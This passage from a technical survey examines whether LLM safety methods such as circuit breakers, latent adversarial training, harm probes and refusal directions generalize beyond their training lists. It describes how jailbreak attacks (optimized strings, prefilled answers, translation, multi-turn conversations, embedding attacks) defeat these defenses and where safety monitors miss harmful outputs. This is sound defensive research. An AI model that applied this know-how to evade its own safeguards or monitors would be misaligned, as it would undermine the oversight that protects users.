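### Variety or number

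Most longer lists also contain more examples, so it is often unclear whether the added variety or the added examples helped. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, for instance, the six-language run had six times as many examples as the English run. A few comparisons, including the one by Del Pinal and colleagues, hold the amount of training fixed.

Peng and colleagues trained their classifier on between zero and 1,000 machine-written imitations of each attack, repeating examples when they had fewer so that the dataset stayed the same size. The average success rate of attacks, across both the training versions and the altered ones, was about 12% without imitations and 1.3% with 1,000. Since the number of training examples didn't change, the improvement came from variety within each attack strategy.

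*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained computer-use agents for a fixed number of steps on different mixtures of examples. Agents trained only to complete tasks avoided 6.7% of attacks. Adding examples of handling risks during a task raised this to 13.0%, so learning to handle risks barely taught the agents when to stop. Also adding 81 examples of explicit refusal raised it to 66.3%, a much larger gain than the more numerous risk-handling examples produced.

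The theory gives a reason for this. More examples from familiar environments reduce random error, but examples from a different environment can change which rule fits best. In the toy refusal example, pooled training follows the wording no matter how much data comes from environments A and B. It switches to intent once more than about 13% of the data comes from a new kind of prompt, in which the wording gives the right answer only 10% of the time.

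Unlike the toy model, large models can tell the kinds of prompt apart and learn a different rule for each. GPT-4o did this when it behaved well in chat and badly in code-like formats, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction for nonlinear models works the same way. Adding a new kind of prompt to training may then teach the model an exception for that kind and leave its behavior on the next unlisted kind unchanged. One rule for all prompts and separate rules for each kind fit the training data equally well, so a developer can't tell from a low training loss which the model has learned.

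## Does training against harmful internal computation remove the need for a list?

Training that targets representations is meant to avoid relying on a list of prompts by acting on the activations that accompany harmful output. This approach depends on the assumption that those activations are similar whatever the prompt looks like.

### An assumed invariant

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has to find a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, using only the differences between training environments. Representation-targeting training instead starts with a representation the developer already believes is invariant and learns only how to act on it.

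In the toy refusal example, if a developer gives the learner the intent cue and withholds the wording, environment A alone is enough, and the learned rule is right 75% of the time both in A and in deployment. The environment counts for linear models don't apply because they come from the search over representations, and here there is no search. But if the developer has mistaken wording for intent, the rule is right 80% of the time in A and 10% in deployment, and the developer can't detect the mistake from A alone. Comparing A with B would expose it, because wording is more reliable in B. So the developer needs fewer environments for training but still needs several to check the assumption.

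The best-known method of this kind comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They assume that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", and conclude that developers only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than identify every input that could trigger harm. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, similarly assume that a concept has the same representation under different formats.

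This is plausible because an attacker can word a request in many ways but still needs a usable answer. But answers can vary too, since an attacker can ask for one in another language, as computer code, or spread over several messages.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues train on two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety restrictions. A model such as Llama 3 would normally refuse these requests, so its activations might reflect refusal instead of harmful output. Zou and colleagues avoid this by deleting requests and keeping the harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

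Let $\mathrm{rep}_{orig}(x)$ be the activations of the original model on text $x$, and $\mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x)$ those of the copy in training. For harmful text $x_s$ and retained text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\mathrm{rep}_{orig}(x_s), \mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x_s)\right)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \left\|\mathrm{rep}_{orig}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x_r)\right\|_2$$

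The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore rotates the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, and then has no further effect. The second loss keeps the activations on all other text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. Under attack, the resulting model often starts a harmful answer and then produces nonsense.

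Neither loss compares environments. Circuit breakers amount to pooled training on a list of harmful answers, except that the training targets the model's internal representations instead of its output.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in the original results for Mistral-7B. The adversarially trained baseline learned to resist one kind of attack, in which an algorithm optimizes a string of characters to break the model.

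| Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained | Circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Optimized strings | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average over all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

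The adversarially trained model was slightly better against the attack it had trained on but much worse against most of the others. Circuit breakers were trained on none of these attacks but lowered the success rate of all of them. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. However, Zou and colleagues chose their hyperparameters using attack cases from the same benchmark's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to them. Circuit breakers also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

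### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for the change to the activations that does the most damage, and trains the model to behave well despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use pairs of answers to the same harmful request, a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$. Write the model as $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$, where $f_\theta$ turns a prompt into activations and $g_\theta$ turns activations into output. In simplified form, the method solves

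$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\ y_i\right), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\ \tilde{y}_i\right)$$

$\delta_i$ is the perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The model then learns to refuse under that perturbation. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions.

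This training is close to distributionally robust optimization (DRO) over a ball around each training prompt, with distance measured in the model's activations instead of in changed characters. If the model refuses a request under every perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$, it also refuses any rewording that moves the activations by no more than $\epsilon$, and nobody has to list those rewordings.

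The guarantee is hard to use because it doesn't specify which rewordings move the activations by less than $\epsilon$. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limits by trial and error, and their search for the worst perturbation is approximate. Similar behavior also doesn't imply nearby activations, as Irpan and colleagues' consistency training of Gemma 3 4B showed.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding adversarial perturbations to refusal training on Llama 3 8B reduced attack success rates from 14.3% to 3.3% for prompts rewritten by another language model, from 13.5% to 6.8% for attacks that supply the start of the answer, and from 3.9% to 0.9% for optimized strings. None of these attacks was in the training data. The training also perturbed the numerical encoding of the input, so the gain doesn't come from the deeper layers alone. The model trained with perturbations scored 2.6 points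 lower on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and manual testers still found prompts that broke it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They report that it improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. An unknown trigger is a shift the developer can't have listed, so this supports the idea that perturbing activations can help with inputs that aren't on a list.

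### What later evaluations found

Soon after circuit breakers appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) argued that their claimed robustness might be overstated. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate with a few changes to an attack that directly optimizes the model's numerical inputs. The attack requires the model's weights, so the result matters most for openly released models.

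Simko and colleagues tried six configurations of a similar attack on Llama 3 8B and kept the most harmful result for each request. According to one automatic judge, the attack succeeded for 100% of requests on the original model and 90% with circuit breakers. According to another, it succeeded for 90% and 29%. They attribute such gaps between the judges to the first judge's tendency to count an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers thus often spoiled the harmful answer without preventing the model from starting it.

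Results on longer conversations conflict with the assumption itself. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) kept the text of a harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw. With more history, the activations on the same answer generally looked more benign. They also found that circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues had trained and tested on single requests, protected much less well against attacks that extended over several turns. The detailed analysis covers only five conversations, but it directly compares activations on the same harmful output in different contexts.

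*AnchorRep* (2026) compares the released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, which outsiders usually test, to a model retrained from the official recipe. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational quality out of ten, the released model scored 0.76 points higher than the original Llama 3 model, while the retrained one scored 0.18 points lower. Results for the released model may therefore not describe the method exactly.

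### The harmful examples are a list

Circuit breakers replace a list of inputs with a list of harmful outputs, and the rerouting loss applies only to those outputs. To test the effect of a narrow list, Zou and colleagues split their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested it on the others. For Llama 3, protection against a missing category depended largely on how close it was to the training category, and a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was more robust to missing categories. The Llama results resemble those of ordinary refusal training, where broader lists of harms and nearby languages transferred better.

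The list also had to include formats. When Zou and colleagues extended the method to images and tool calls, they added harmful examples of each. Under the strongest test, the model trained on harmful tool calls made such calls in response to 14% of requests, compared with 82% for the original model. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on harmful text would have done.

Simko and colleagues measured transfer to new formats inside the model. They took 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and made variants of each by translating the text into five languages and capitalizing letters at random. For every variant $a$ of an original text $t_i$, they compared how far the defense had moved the activations on the variant with how far it had moved them on the original text, and then kept the smallest ratio:

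$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{a} \frac{m(a)}{m(t_i)}$$

Here $m(t)$ is the distance by which the defense moved the activations on text $t$, and $N$ is the number of behaviors. A value of 1 means that the defense affects even the least affected variant as strongly as the original. For circuit breakers, the value was 0.63 with ordinary distance and 0.49 with cosine distance. So changes of language and capitalization that kept the meaning intact preserved about half the effect in the worst case.

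Their own method raised these figures to 0.80 and 0.70. It pulls the activations on all harmful examples toward a common average, pushes them away from those on benign examples, and finds harder examples with perturbations like those used in latent adversarial training. Better training can evidently widen the transfer. But the ratio measures how far activations move, and a smaller movement could still stop a harmful answer.

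A list of harmful examples can also teach the wrong target. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether a prompt is harmful. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes were almost always at least 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they recognized as harmful between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful datasets they had not seen.

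To find out what the probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning a request for making a bomb into one for making bread. The probes misclassified most of these as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. Paraphrasing the harmless requests raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

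This repeats the toy example, with phrasing in place of blunt wording. The harmful requests shared a style that the harmless ones lacked, and the activations encode style as well as harm. The result shows that contrasting two lists can fail to isolate a stable harm signal, but not that the activations lack one.

Zou and colleagues had better results with probes that checked the model's answer as it appeared and stopped the answer if any word looked harmful. On Llama 3, these reduced the average attack success rate across five settings from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The probes learned from a more varied list that included harmless requests that look harmful, which may explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues also note that the attackers did not know about the probes.

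### Does the direction stay the same?

Many studies summarize harm or refusal by a single direction. They average the activations on harmful prompts, average those on harmless prompts and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{harmful} - \bar{h}_{harmless}$$

Deleting the refusal direction from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If the direction is the same in every environment, a training target learned from a short list of environments could also work in the ones not listed.

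The strongest support comes from tests across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the same prompts into 14 languages and found that the refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Deleting the English direction removed refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The main exception was Yoruba, in which the models already had little tendency to refuse. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced harmful answers to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

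Yet these models still answered many more harmful requests in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to how clearly the harmful and harmless prompts separate in each language. On their score, where higher values mean more clearly separated clusters, Llama 3.1 8B got 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The gap was smaller for Gemma.

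Parallel directions are therefore not enough for invariance in IRM's sense, which requires a given reading to imply the same probability of harm in every environment. Suppose English and another language share a direction, and readings along it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmful and harmless prompts, which are equally common. Harmful and harmless prompts average $+2$ and $-2$ in English, but $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ in the other language. A reading of 1 then implies a 98% chance of harm in English and a 73% chance in the other language. A defense that reacts to any reading above zero misses 2% of harmful prompts in English and 31% in the other language.

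With images, as with languages, a model's ability to refuse carries over better than the recognition of harm that triggers refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions from text also increase refusal on unsafe images, but separate safe from unsafe images properly only after a correction removes the dominant visual component. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful text reliably activates the computation behind refusal, but risky combinations of image and text often do not. Adding the text direction makes the model more likely to refuse those combinations.

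The evidence across categories of harm is divided. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and found that the probes' directions lie in a space of very few dimensions. If that space had five dimensions, for example, five sufficiently different kinds of harm would span it, and the list could be short. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a signal that rises through a model's layers on harmful prompts and stays near zero on benign ones. It reports the same pattern in four model families and across harm categories and paraphrases.

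Other measurements find more than one target:

- Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to angles of roughly 50 to 65 degrees, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety-related directions were more alike than the rest, which included refusals of vague or impossible requests. Adding any of the 11 nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused.
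- *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two components in the same model. Deleting one mainly reduced refusals of harmful requests, while deleting the other mainly reduced refusals of questions about the model itself.
- *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removed the component that 11 risk categories share and studied what remained of each. In some categories the remainder still encoded harmfulness, and in some it still induced refusal, with the second pattern varying more between models.
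- *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that activations on different sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those on useful prompts.

These findings fit together fairly well if harm has a large shared component and smaller ones specific to categories. Training against the shared component would then protect against many unlisted harms, but the amount of protection would vary by category and model.

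It is also unclear which direction to target. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a task in which pushing along the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction has opposite effects. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A target derived from refused requests may therefore capture the decision to refuse instead of the harm.

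Neither the refusal reading nor the harm reading is dependable on requests the model answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set an alarm threshold that 1% of benign prompts exceed. In one group of test requests, the refusal reading exceeded it for 94% of those the model refused and 27% of those it answered. The harm reading showed the same pattern. A direction that looks stable on refused prompts can thus be weak on successful attacks, which matter most.

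Nearly all these direction studies measure activations on prompts, but the claim behind circuit breakers concerns harmful output. There is less evidence on outputs, and it comes mainly from Simko and colleagues' ratios and Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations. Both groups found that the context or format of an answer changes what happens inside the model.

### What a guarantee would need

Suppose that every harmful answer, in every environment, requires the model's activations to enter a region $H$ of activation space, and that the trained model's activations never enter $H$. Then the model never gives a harmful answer. This is the guarantee a developer would want, and it follows immediately from the two premises, so the only difficulty is in showing that both premises hold.

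The first premise is a claim about all environments, but a developer can check it in only some of them. IRM has the same problem, because it must generalize from its training environments to all environments. Declaring an invariant in advance doesn't solve this problem, because a declared invariant, like a learned one, can hold in every environment on the list and fail in others. Harmful answers late in a long conversation appear to be an example of this failure.

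The second premise is a claim about generalization. A low rerouting loss means that the activations have moved on the harmful training examples, but they may have moved less on other harmful text. Even on the training examples, the loss only requires the new activations to be at right angles to the old ones. Each activation vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which leaves a 4,095-dimensional space at right angles to the old vector. The loss doesn't rule out that some directions in that space also support a harmful answer, but circuit breakers usually produce nonsense, which suggests that most don't.

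Zou, Sheshadri, Simko and their colleagues support their methods with experiments but don't prove either premise. Simko and colleagues say that robustness to every attack is not guaranteed. The theorems of Arjovsky, Rosenfeld, Dwork and their colleagues don't establish the first premise, because they assume that the environments have a certain structure or are randomly sampled, and neither assumption implies that harmful answers share an internal state. Montasser and colleagues come closer, since their theorem starts from known transformations that leave the right answer unchanged. But it covers only a stated set of input transformations, so relying on it would again require the list of rewordings that representation-targeting training was meant to replace.
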